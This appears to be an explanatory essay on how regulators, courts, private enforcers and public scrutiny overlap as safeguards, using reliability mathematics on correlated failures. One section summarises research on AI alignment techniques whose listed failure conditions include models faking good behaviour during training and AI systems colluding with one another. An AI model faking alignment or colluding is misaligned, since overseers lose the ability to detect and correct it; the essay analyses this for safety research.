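# Overlapping Oversight of Powerful Technologies: When Safeguards Cover for Each Other and When They Fail Together

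## Four kinds of oversight and what it means for them to overlap

Oversight of a dangerous technology means finding out what can go wrong with it and getting the company behind it to act on that. Companies do a good deal of this themselves by testing what they sell. An oversight mechanism is an institution or practice outside the company that can discover a danger from its technology and make the company change course. Medicines, cars, aircraft and nuclear reactors are each subject to several such mechanisms at once. To some degree, so is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a handful of companies build.

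The mechanisms fall into four kinds: regulators, courts, private enforcement and public scrutiny. They overlap in that more than one of them could in principle catch the same danger. People tend to find this reassuring, since a lawsuit or a newspaper can sometimes pick up what an inspector misses. Whether that happens depends a lot on why the inspector missed it.

### The four kinds

A regulator is a public agency with legal authority to set rules for an industry and check that firms follow them. For example, a regulator's inspector can examine a new restaurant's kitchen and refuse it permission to open before anyone falls ill. Using rules, licences and inspections to control an activity before it causes harm is before-harm oversight, which lawyers call *ex ante* oversight.

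Courts mostly provide after-harm, or *ex post*, oversight, which is control through liability and penalties once damage has occurred. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. If your neighbour cuts down a tree and it falls through your roof, you can sue, and a court can make the neighbour pay for the roof. Under a negligence rule, the neighbour pays only if they took less care than the law requires, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Courts don't inspect trees beforehand, so they improve safety largely because people who know they would have to pay for damage hire somebody competent.

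Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, use tree-felling to show why a society might prefer liability to regulation. The threat of a lawsuit costs much less than a permit system covering every garden. Air pollution is the opposite case, because good rules cost less than having each person who breathes the smoke sue each polluter.

Private enforcement also runs through the courts, but the person suing does a job that would otherwise fall to an official. *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States* (Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer, 2011) describes it as a government's decision to rely on private actors to enforce the law, in place of public officials or in addition to them. If a bookkeeper notices that the clinic she works for bills a public health programme for appointments that never took place, an American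 statute, the False Claims Act, lets her sue on the government's behalf. She has to notify the government, which may then take over the case. The public has a larger stake in her suit than in one over your roof, because a fraud on everyone continues if she gives up.

Rights of this kind are common. Researchers who studied American state law wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that, by a very conservative count, more than 3,500 state provisions let private people sue, and that the number could be as high as about 10,000. These provisions cover subjects from privacy to veterinary care. An earlier count found about 300 in federal law.

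In public scrutiny, journalists, outside researchers, campaign groups and insiders who speak out find problems and press for action. For example, a parent photographs a cracked bolt on a playground swing, the local paper prints the picture, and the council closes the swing that afternoon, though no law obliges it to respond. Scrutiny can come before or after harm, since the parent may spot the bolt before or after a child falls.

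### Four steps from danger to change

However different these mechanisms look, each has to get through the same four steps before it makes anyone safer:

1. Learn of the danger. Somebody has to know that a thing is causing harm, or could.
2. Trace it to its source, down to the product and the company responsible.
3. Have the power to act, whether that means a legal right to sue, authority to order a recall, or simply the freedom to publish.
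4. Make the company change. A fine that costs less than the repair may well leave the product as it was.

A mechanism that manages three of the four achieves roughly nothing on its own.

Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* lists the circumstances in which statutes work better than lawsuits. In most of them, a lawsuit fails at one of these steps. When smoke from many chimneys makes many people ill, no victim can trace the illness to a particular chimney. When a loss is spread thinly over many people, none of them has much reason to sue, so the power to act goes unused. A company too poor to pay for the damage has little to fear from a judgment, and so little reason to change. She also cites research on medical malpractice in which only one injury in ten led to a lawsuit. But writing and enforcing rules takes time and money, so she thinks lawsuits are the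 better tool for very improbable events, which an agency could cover only by regulating far too much.

An invented gas water heater shows how the steps can separate the mechanisms. The heater has a rubber seal that keeps the exhaust out of the house. After about three winters the seal shrinks, and on cold nights a little carbon monoxide, which has no smell, leaks into the room. Most people who live with the heater get headaches, and a few die.

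The regulator tested the heater before it went on sale. Its rules required a test of a new unit, and a new unit is safe, so the regulator never learns of the danger and has no particular reason to look again.

One family whose father died does go to court. They know that carbon monoxide killed him, and the court has the power it needs. But the house also had an old gas stove and a half-blocked chimney, and the landlord has thrown the heater away. The case fails at the tracing step because the expert witnesses cannot agree on where the gas came from.

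Meanwhile, a technician who services these heaters has measured the leak in forty homes and knows which part causes it. She would happily sue but cannot, because she has suffered no injury herself and the only statute that rewards informants covers fraud against the government, which never bought one of these heaters.

So she takes her measurements to a newspaper. The reporter needs nobody's permission to publish, and the story runs on the front page. But builders and landlords choose the water heaters that tenants use, so sales hold up. The manufacturer issues a statement, and the seal stays as it was. Public scrutiny fails only at the last step, getting the problem fixed.

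Four mechanisms have failed and the heater is still on sale. The situation is still fairly promising, because each mechanism can get what it lacks from another. The regulator could order a recall now, since the information it was missing is on the front page. The next family to sue can call the technician as a witness.

Suppose instead that no technician measures anything. The only people who have ever run the heater through three winters are the manufacturer's own engineers, and their results stay in the company's files. Doctors blame the headaches on flu and the deaths on weak hearts. The regulator, the family, the would-be informant and the reporter all stop at the first step, because nobody outside the company knows there is anything to look for. There are still four mechanisms, but they give far less protection than before. An extra safeguard helps only by catching what the others miss,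 so four that stop at the same step are worth only slightly more than one. The small benefit is that each adds another chance of a lucky break, such as a doctor who orders the right blood test and mentions the result to someone. Doubling the number of reporters would barely help, while getting the test results out of the company's files would help all four mechanisms.

### Words for overlap

Mechanisms are complements when each catches what the other misses or makes the other work better. The newspaper and the regulator were complements in the first version of the heater story. Mechanisms are substitutes when one reduces the use or value of the other. For example, diners who see an inspector's certificate in the window may stop asking what the kitchen looks like.

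According to Kolstad and colleagues, economists had generally treated regulation and liability as substitutes, and their usual advice was to pick whichever cost less to run. Actual policy looked nothing like that. A cement works next to a hospital, for instance, may face zoning rules beforehand and a nuisance suit afterwards. To find out when the combination makes sense, Kolstad and colleagues modelled a firm that has to decide how much care to take without knowing how much care a court will demand if there is an accident. Writing *x* for the level of care, the firm minimises

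C(x) + A(x) · R(x),

where C is the cost of the care, A the expected cost of accidents, and R the chance that a court will find the care inadequate and make the firm pay. Society would like the firm to minimise C(x) + A(x), with no R in it.

Uncertainty about what a court will demand gives a firm two opposing incentives. The firm might escape paying, which tempts it to take too little care, but extra care also lowers its chance of having to pay, which encourages it to take too much. If the court's demands are uncertain enough, the first incentive is stronger and the firm takes too little care. The 1987 example of such uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology. If the demands are predictable enough, as they might be for car accidents, the firm takes too much care. A legal minimum always pushes care upwards, so adding a regulator to a court helps in the uncertain case and does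 harm in the predictable one. The same two mechanisms can therefore be worth combining for one technology and not for another. The model assumes that the regulator enforces its minimum perfectly and that the firm can always pay, and neither assumption is safe in practice.

A further result is that, where both mechanisms are worth having, the regulator should generally set its minimum below the level of care that would be right if it acted alone, because fear of liability supplies the rest. Rose-Ackerman would instead mostly have courts adopt the agency's standard as the measure of due care, since a court that demands more upsets the balance of costs and benefits that the agency has already struck. But she accepts lawsuits seeking more care where a statute explicitly sets only a minimum. The remaining disagreement is over whether a given rule is the agency's best estimate of the right amount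 of care or only the least it will tolerate.

Engineering has better terms than economics for describing how safeguards fail. Redundancy means having more than one safeguard against the same danger, such as two smoke alarms in a hallway, so that one can fail without disaster. If both alarms run off the same household circuit, a power cut disables them together. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail through one shared cause. Diversity means building safeguards on different designs, information or people so that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, such as running one alarm off the mains and the other off a battery.

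The nuclear industry has thought hard about these distinctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts spare equipment as redundant whether it is identical or diverse, so redundant equipment may still fail from a shared cause. Its safety glossary describes diversity as redundancy with different attributes, such as working principles, manufacturers or design teams. One of its examples is a reactor that shuts down on either high pressure or high temperature. The glossary also describes "defence in depth", the practice of placing several levels of protection one behind another, and treats their independent effectiveness as a necessary part of it.

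*Taxonomy for Common-Cause Failure Vulnerability and Mitigation* (Wood, Korsah and colleagues, 2015), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, divides a common-cause failure into two parts. Several systems share a hidden fault, which may do no damage for years, and then an event triggers it in all of them before anyone can repair them. With the smoke alarms, the shared circuit is the fault and the power cut is the trigger. In the second heater story, the fault is that every outside mechanism depends on information that only the manufacturer has, and the trigger is the third winter. The dependence may have gone unnoticed until then.

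According to Wood and colleagues, American nuclear regulators' guidance holds that different manufacturers' names on two systems are generally not enough on their own to establish that the systems are diverse. Oversight can have a similar problem. A regulator, a court and a newspaper have different names, staff and powers, but if all three rely on the same company's account of its own tests, those differences matter little at this first step.

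*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that common-cause failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy to achieve high reliability. It adds that specialists have no standard definition of the term, so different studies may count different things.

Correlated failure is a broader idea than common-cause failure. It occurs when safeguards miss the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two mechanisms each miss one danger in ten, they would both miss about one in a hundred if their failures were independent, and a higher joint rate means the failures are correlated. A common cause produces correlation, but so do dangers that are hard for anyone to notice because they are slow or look like ordinary illness. Correlation can therefore show up in the record before anyone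 has explained it, whereas identifying a common-cause failure requires finding the shared cause.

Three bodies of writing, which developed largely separately, bear on when overlapping oversight of a technology by regulators, courts, private enforcers and the public is robust and when it only appears to be. In work that owes much to Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), economists study which mix of liability and regulation, or which one alone, gives companies the right incentives to be careful. Research on redundancy in government runs from Martin Landau, who in 1969 pointed to the airliner as "a very redundant system", to Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). It examines whether assigning several agencies to one task is wasteful or protects against failure, given that agencies, unlike mechanical parts, choose how hard to work. Safety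 engineers study how much several safeguards are worth when they can fail together, and how much diversity is enough, which Wood and colleagues still considered an open question for the digital controls of nuclear plants.

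## The arithmetic of several safeguards

Suppose that four safeguards watch for the same kind of danger and that each misses 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, then knowing that one safeguard has missed a danger tells you nothing about whether the others will miss it too. You can find the chance that all four miss by multiplying:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

If four safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and their failures are independent, together they would miss one in 10,000, or 0.01%. A single safeguard that good would be very hard to build, whereas four that each miss one in ten sound achievable. This is much of the appeal of overlapping oversight.

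*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of the ten add no protection.

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Unfortunately, even a little dependence moves the answer a long way.

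### Shared causes

Nuclear engineers ran into this early, because reactors carry several copies of important parts. Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, introduced what engineers now call the beta-factor model. Imagine a reactor with *n* identical pumps, any one of which could keep it cool, and let each pump fail with probability Q. The model splits Q into two parts. A share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable every pump at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes particular to that pump. The chance that all *n* pumps fail is then roughly

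βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ

where βQ is the shared cause and the other term is *n* separate pieces of bad luck.

If the four safeguards each miss 10% of dangers, and a tenth of each one's misses have a shared cause, that cause lets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of dangers past all four. Their separate misses let through only another 0.09⁴, or about 0.00007. So about 1% of dangers get past all four safeguards, a hundred times the 0.01% that independence implies.

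| Number of safeguards | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 1% of misses have a shared cause | All miss, if 10% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.197% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.110% | 1.007% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% | 1.001% |

Extra safeguards reduce only the separate part of the miss rate, so the joint miss rate can never drop below βQ. In the right-hand column, a fifth safeguard takes the rate from 1.007% to 1.001%. Halving the share of misses with a common cause would take it to about 0.5%. Once you have three safeguards, finding out what they have in common is usually more useful than adding a fourth.

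There are decent figures for how large the shared part is in American reactors. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) reports that when something fails in a group of two redundant parts, a shared cause disables both about 2% of the time. A shared cause disables all the parts about 0.5% of the time in a group of three and about 0.25% of the time in a group of four. These averages come from records for 1997 to 2015 and are roughly half the averages for 1991 to 2005.

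The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, however big the group is. But some shared causes disable only some of the parts, such as two of four. The reactor figures fall as groups get larger, so the model is too pessimistic about large groups.

Some cases are also worse than the averages. The worst in the study are the travelling screens, which are moving filters at a plant's water intake. When extreme environmental conditions clog a screen, all the screens in the group fail about 15% of the time in groups of two and 6% in groups of three. Screens at one intake filter the same water, so what clogs one will often reach the next.

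The best-known case of this kind is the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. About fifty minutes later a tsunami hit the site. Seawater flooded some generators and the switchgear that carried power from others, and wrecked the pumps that supplied cooling water to still others. Only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators kept supplying power. The reactors in units 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

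The surviving generator served unit 6. It stood above ground in its own building, its switchgear stayed dry, and it was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps. It supplied enough power to keep units 5 and 6 safe. Two of the lost generators were also air-cooled and stayed dry, but their switchgear was in a basement that flooded. Air cooling therefore helped only where the other equipment the generator relied on also stayed dry. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing independently, the chance of ten failing by coincidence would be one in ten billion. That figure would have been useless for planning, because what mattered was the chance of one large wave.

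The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sorts the links that let one cause affect several parts into functional links, such as shared equipment or a common input; spatial links, such as a shared room; and human links, such as the same designers, procedures or maintenance crew. Fukushima was mostly a spatial case. Institutions seldom share a location, but they can easily share a human link, such as experts who all trained in the same place.

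### Dangers that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can also fail together when no single event, such as a wave, disables them all. Some dangers are harder than others for every safeguard to spot, so multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates underestimates the chance that all of them miss the same danger.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* while studying N-version programming. In this method, several teams separately write a program to do the same job, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The hope is that the teams will make different mistakes.

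The proof is short, and it works just as well for inspectors as for programs. Pick one danger, *x*, and write θ(x) for the chance that a safeguard of a given kind misses it. You can think of θ as the danger's difficulty, close to 0 for an obvious one and close to 1 for one that almost nobody would notice. Assume that two safeguards of this kind work entirely separately, so that for this one danger their misses are independent. The chance that both miss it is θ(x)². To get the joint miss rate, average over all dangers, writing E for the average:

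P(both miss) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one danger to the next, is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two safeguards of the same kind failed independently, the chance that both miss a danger would be the square of the average chance that one does. The actual chance is higher by the variance in the miss rate across dangers, so the pair always does worse than independent safeguards would, unless all dangers are equally hard to catch.

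For example, suppose two safeguards each miss 2% of the dangers in an easy half and 18% of those in a hard half, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both miss 0.02² = 0.0004 of the easy half and 0.18² = 0.0324 of the hard half. The average is 0.0164, so both miss 1.64% of all dangers instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall. The extra 0.64% is the variance of the miss rate across dangers.

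Two safeguards with no contact at all can have related failures, because a miss by one is evidence that the danger is hard to catch. Before anyone has looked, a danger is equally likely to be easy or hard to catch. Once the first safeguard has missed it, there is a 90% chance that it is one of the hard ones, which raises the second safeguard's chance of missing it from 10% to 16.4%.

The gap widens with more safeguards. Four of this kind would all miss about 0.05% of dangers, five times the 0.01% at the start of this section. If 10% of dangers are invisible to this kind of safeguard and the rest are obvious, any number of copies will together miss 10%.

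### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had already exposed many of the specification's ambiguities, and Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another.

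Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst got 99% of the inputs right. At these failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

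Any bad habits that students picked up at the same university do not explain the result. One program from Irvine failed on 97 of the million inputs. A program from Virginia failed on 323, including 94 of those 97. By chance, you would expect the two to overlap on about 0.03 inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were understandable. Four programmers compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which works in pure mathematics but goes wrong on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. In a questionnaire, the students also mostly named the same parts of the problem as hardest, as you would expect if the difficulty lies largely in the problem itself.

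Another possible explanation from Knight and Leveson, which I think matters more for oversight, is that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes but leave behind misconceptions that many people share. A product on sale has usually been through its maker's own tests, so the dangers still in it are likely to be the ones that are hard to see. On average, an outside inspector will therefore find them harder to detect than the full range of things that could have gone wrong.

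The experiment used short programs and only one problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. They also say that it doesn't make N-version programming useless, only less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), finds clear evidence that several versions are somewhat more reliable than one, but no agreement about how much more.

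The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program again, now that language models have made programs easy to write. If students on opposite sides of the United States made the same mistakes, there's no obvious reason to expect several programs from one language model to share fewer mistakes.

### Safeguards with opposite blind spots

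Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to safeguards of the same kind, for which the same dangers are hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to safeguards of different kinds. Write θ_A(x) for the chance that safeguard A misses danger *x*, and θ_B(x) for the chance that B does. For one danger, both miss with probability θ_A(x) · θ_B(x). Averaging over all dangers gives

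P(both miss) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, replaces the variance. It is positive if the dangers that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, zero if there is no tendency either way, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two safeguards fail together less often than they would if they were independent.

The safeguard that misses 2% of one half of dangers and 18% of the other can be paired with one that has the opposite pattern. Both then miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of the dangers in each half, so the joint miss rate is 0.36%. It would be 1.64% for two safeguards with the same pattern, though each safeguard misses 10% on its own in both cases. The covariance of the two opposite safeguards' miss rates is −0.64%.

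In these terms, two safeguards are complements, each catching what the other misses, exactly when the covariance of their difficulties is negative. The regulator and the technician in the water heater story are a rough example, because the technician finds slow faults that the regulator misses but seldom sees a fault that kills people on the first night.

The table shows how much the pattern matters. In each row, the existing safeguard misses 2% of the first half of the dangers and 18% of the second half.

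| Safeguard to add | Misses in first half | Misses in second half | Its own average | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | 2% | 18% | 10% | 1.64% |
| No pattern | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Opposite pattern | 18% | 2% | 10% | 0.36% |
| Same pattern, twice as good | 1% | 9% | 5% | 0.82% |
| Opposite pattern, half as good | 36% | 4% | 20% | 0.72% |

As the last two rows show, a safeguard that misses 20% of dangers can be a better addition than one that misses 5%, if it catches more of the dangers that the other safeguards miss. Someone choosing between these two by their individual records would pick the worse one. Dung and Mai make the same point about AI safety research, which they argue should often favour techniques that fail under unusual conditions over techniques that fail less often but under the same conditions as the rest.

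Improving each safeguard can make the combination worse. Suppose the two safeguards with opposite patterns adopt the same manual, and each then misses 1% of the first half and 15% of the second. Each now misses 8% of dangers overall instead of 10%, but the share that both miss rises from 0.36% to 1.13%, because both are now weak on the same half. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar trade-off in software, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but can also make the versions less diverse.

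The algebra also applies outside software, and Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies models of this kind to redundant and diverse systems more broadly. For institutions, the weak point is the assumption that the two safeguards work separately on any given danger. That assumption fails when a court waits for a regulator's findings, or when a reporter finds a story by reading court filings.

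### When nobody outside knows

So far each safeguard has had at least some chance of catching every danger. An outside mechanism has no chance if the danger never becomes known outside the company. Let *k* be the chance that it does become known, and let *m* be the chance that all the mechanisms miss a danger that has become known. Then

P(at least one catches it) = k · (1 − m)

The best possible value of *m* is zero, so the answer cannot exceed *k*. If 70% of dangers become known outside, outside mechanisms can catch at most 70% of all dangers, however many mechanisms there are.

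The share of dangers caught approaches its limit, *k*, after only a few mechanisms. With *k* at 70% and mechanisms that each independently miss 10% of the known dangers, one mechanism catches 63% of all dangers, two catch 69.3%, and four catch 69.99%. If *k* rose to 80%, a single mechanism would catch 72%, more than any number of mechanisms could catch with *k* at 70%.

This is the same result as Eckhardt and Lee's, with 30% of dangers having a difficulty of exactly 1 for everyone outside the company. The result also applies to the later steps a mechanism has to get through. If every mechanism needs evidence that traces a harm to a product, and that evidence exists for only half of the known dangers, the limit falls from 70% to 35%.

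The formula treats *k* as fixed, but some mechanisms raise it, as the newspaper did in the heater story. Counting only the cases that public scrutiny resolves directly may therefore greatly understate its value.

### Seven ways to align an AI

Dung and Mai apply this thinking to AI alignment, the research field that aims to stop AI systems from causing harm. AI companies increasingly describe their safety work as defence in depth. Dung and Mai looked at seven techniques:

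- Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback, in which another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs, and the combined result trains a stronger one.
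- Representation engineering, which finds patterns inside a model that go with concepts such as honesty, and then adjusts them.
- Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and marked each technique as prone to that failure, not prone, or unclear.

| Condition | Techniques prone to failure | Unclear |
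|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more performance than developers will give up | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
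| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The overlap is greatest among the techniques that are easiest to adopt. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all fit into the way companies already build models, and they share five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical marks on all seven. If the marks are right, the three techniques would tend to fail together, so using all of them adds less protection than three independent safeguards would.

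Debate and representation engineering have far fewer failure conditions in common. The only one that clearly makes both fail is dangerous carry-over from training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two techniques, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice in a highly capable general system.

Dung and Mai reached these marks by reasoning from published research and ran no experiments of their own. They mark human feedback as prone to failure at extreme capabilities because people cannot tell whether a statement is true if it lies far enough beyond their understanding. They mark debate the same way, on the grounds that gorillas couldn't judge a debate between humans. Other marks have less support. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models in the original study of narrow bad training had been through AI feedback, so Dung and Mai reasoned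 that AI feedback was similar enough to human feedback to share its weakness.

I would be cautious about using the table for anything quantitative. Dung and Mai count a technique as prone to failure if there is a non-negligible chance that it fails under the condition, so a mark could mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance. The formulas above require those chances and the likelihood of each condition. Two techniques with identical marks could still rarely fail together.

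Some of the individual marks are doubtful too. In their table, Dung and Mai mark amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. Counting both would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four. They also conclude in the discussion that extreme capabilities are a failure condition for Scientist AI, but mark this as unclear in the table. They describe their analysis as highly exploratory and uncertain.

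The broader finding seems more reliable than the mark in any one cell. It depends mainly on three techniques sharing a training method and all needing someone who can judge the model's work. Readers can check both points without relying on the marks.

### Why institutions rarely have these numbers

Knowing how often each mechanism fails on its own doesn't tell us how often they fail together. If a regulator misses 10% of dangers and the courts miss 10%, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0%, if their misses never coincide, to 10%, if they always do. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, which is just one point in that range. I suspect people often settle on it because it's the only one they can calculate from those rates.

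Engineers can sometimes narrow the range by counting past failures. American reactors contain many similar pumps and valves, and a central database collects the failures that operators report. For 1997 to 2020 it holds 405 common-cause events, including 69 in which every part in the group failed completely and at the same time. Even so, Ma and Kvarfordt had to drop some of their more specific estimates because fifteen years of relevant records contained no common-cause events and at most one ordinary failure.

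Oversight has no comparable data. A country typically has one medicines regulator, so there are no near-identical copies to pool. The dangers vary far more than faults in a pump, and lawmakers often change the rules after a scandal, so the old record describes a mechanism that no longer exists. Most seriously, a danger that every mechanism missed goes unrecorded, so its frequency has to be estimated indirectly.

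Even perfect records would often be too short to show that joint misses are rare. To be 95% confident that two mechanisms jointly miss less than 1% of dangers, you would need about 300 dangers without a joint miss. To confirm the 0.01% from the start of this section, you would need about 30,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Institutions are even harder to test, because engineers can run a program a million times but nobody can put a regulator and a court through a million product launches.

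The formulas also assume that each mechanism's miss rate stays the same when others are added. But people may become less careful when they know others are also watching. Scott Sagan raised this problem about adding guards, and Ghaffarzadegan simulates it in *How a System Backfires*.

People can often judge the direction of the covariance without any of these numbers. For example, two agencies that read the same company report will tend to miss the same dangers.

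## Regulators: rules, licences and inspections before harm

Where a regulator gets its information largely determines whether it misses the same dangers as a court or a newspaper. At several stages of a safety agency's work, from the statute that gives it its powers to the recall of a product, the company it oversees supplies most of the facts.

### How a safety agency works

Regulation starts with a statute, in which lawmakers decide what an agency may control. They must judge what is dangerous before the agency has examined anything, so they rely on past disasters and on whoever testifies. American federal law, for example, sorts drugs that people might abuse into numbered schedules, which determine how strictly officials control them. Schedule II includes medicines with a high potential for abuse, such as morphine.

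The agency then sets standards or grants licences. A standard applies to everyone, such as a rule that every circular saw must have a guard. To write a good one, the agency needs to know how many injuries the guard prevents and what it costs, which it learns from accident records, researchers and the saw makers. A licence requires each company to get permission first. Before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medicine, it must determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks when the drug is used as labelled, relying mainly on studies the manufacturer submits. American aviation officials have gone further and let a manufacturer's own employees do some of the certifying, as at Boeing.

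Once a product or factory is running, the agency usually requires the company to report what happens. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also depends heavily on developers' own disclosures. Employers keep injury logs for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, explained why researchers should distrust these logs. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled, presumably because the plants were recording injuries more fully.

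Inspections let officials see conditions for themselves, but officials have to know where to go. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024). About half of inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so inspectors often rely on workers to tell them where to look.

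To punish a company, officials must prove that it broke a rule, and ideally they also know how much it gained by doing so. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid more than $600 million in fines in 2007 for misleading advertising. The drug had brought in $1.1 billion in 2000 alone, according to *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

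A recall requires the agency to trace harm to a product already in use, using evidence from hospitals, coroners and the company. In 2010 the FDA recommended that companies stop selling the painkiller propoxyphene, after new data showed that ordinary doses could be toxic to the heart.

Of all these stages, inspection is the one at which officials routinely collect evidence of their own.

### Harms that suit regulation

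Regulation works best for harms that appear too late, or are too large, to be put right afterwards. Suppose a chemical company with $10 million in assets runs a plant that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would cause $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. It would turn down a $50,000-a-year safety system that removed the risk, even though the system would save everyone else far more than it cost. Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. A rule requiring the safety system works even if the company could never pay for the damage.

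Rose-Ackerman prefers lawsuits for very improbable events. This still makes sense when the company could pay for the harm, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent an accident that would bankrupt it.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, point out that inability to pay damages is mainly a problem with small firms, whereas governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance. They instead justify regulation by its timing. Before building a nuclear plant, a company can learn from the regulator whether its design needs extra precautions. A court would decide the same question after an accident, possibly wrongly, and a company that feared such a mistake could decide not to build a safe plant.

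Timing also matters for slow harms. If a dust causes lung disease twenty years after workers breathe it, the employer may have closed by the time anyone falls ill, but an agency can limit the dust now based on animal studies. When a harm affects many people slightly, an agency can study it once and set one limit, instead of leaving courts to examine many similar cases separately. Both advantages depend on the agency looking for the right thing. The regulator in the water heater story had the power to prevent a slow harm, but it tested only new heaters.

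### What an inspection achieves

Measuring the effect of inspections is hard because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had a bad accident, and injury rates usually fall after a bad year whether or not anybody visits. But from 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012, *Science*) compared 409 of these randomly inspected firms with 409 firms that the agency had not inspected. They matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees where several qualified. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because an inspection can change how carefully an employer keeps its own injury log.

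Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted for at least the five years the researchers studied. Claims at these firms averaged about $25,000 a year, so a 26% cut would save roughly $33,000 over five years. Levine's estimate rises to about $230,000 when it includes medical costs and lost earnings more broadly, but that figure depends on many assumptions, including that all injury costs fall as much as claims did.

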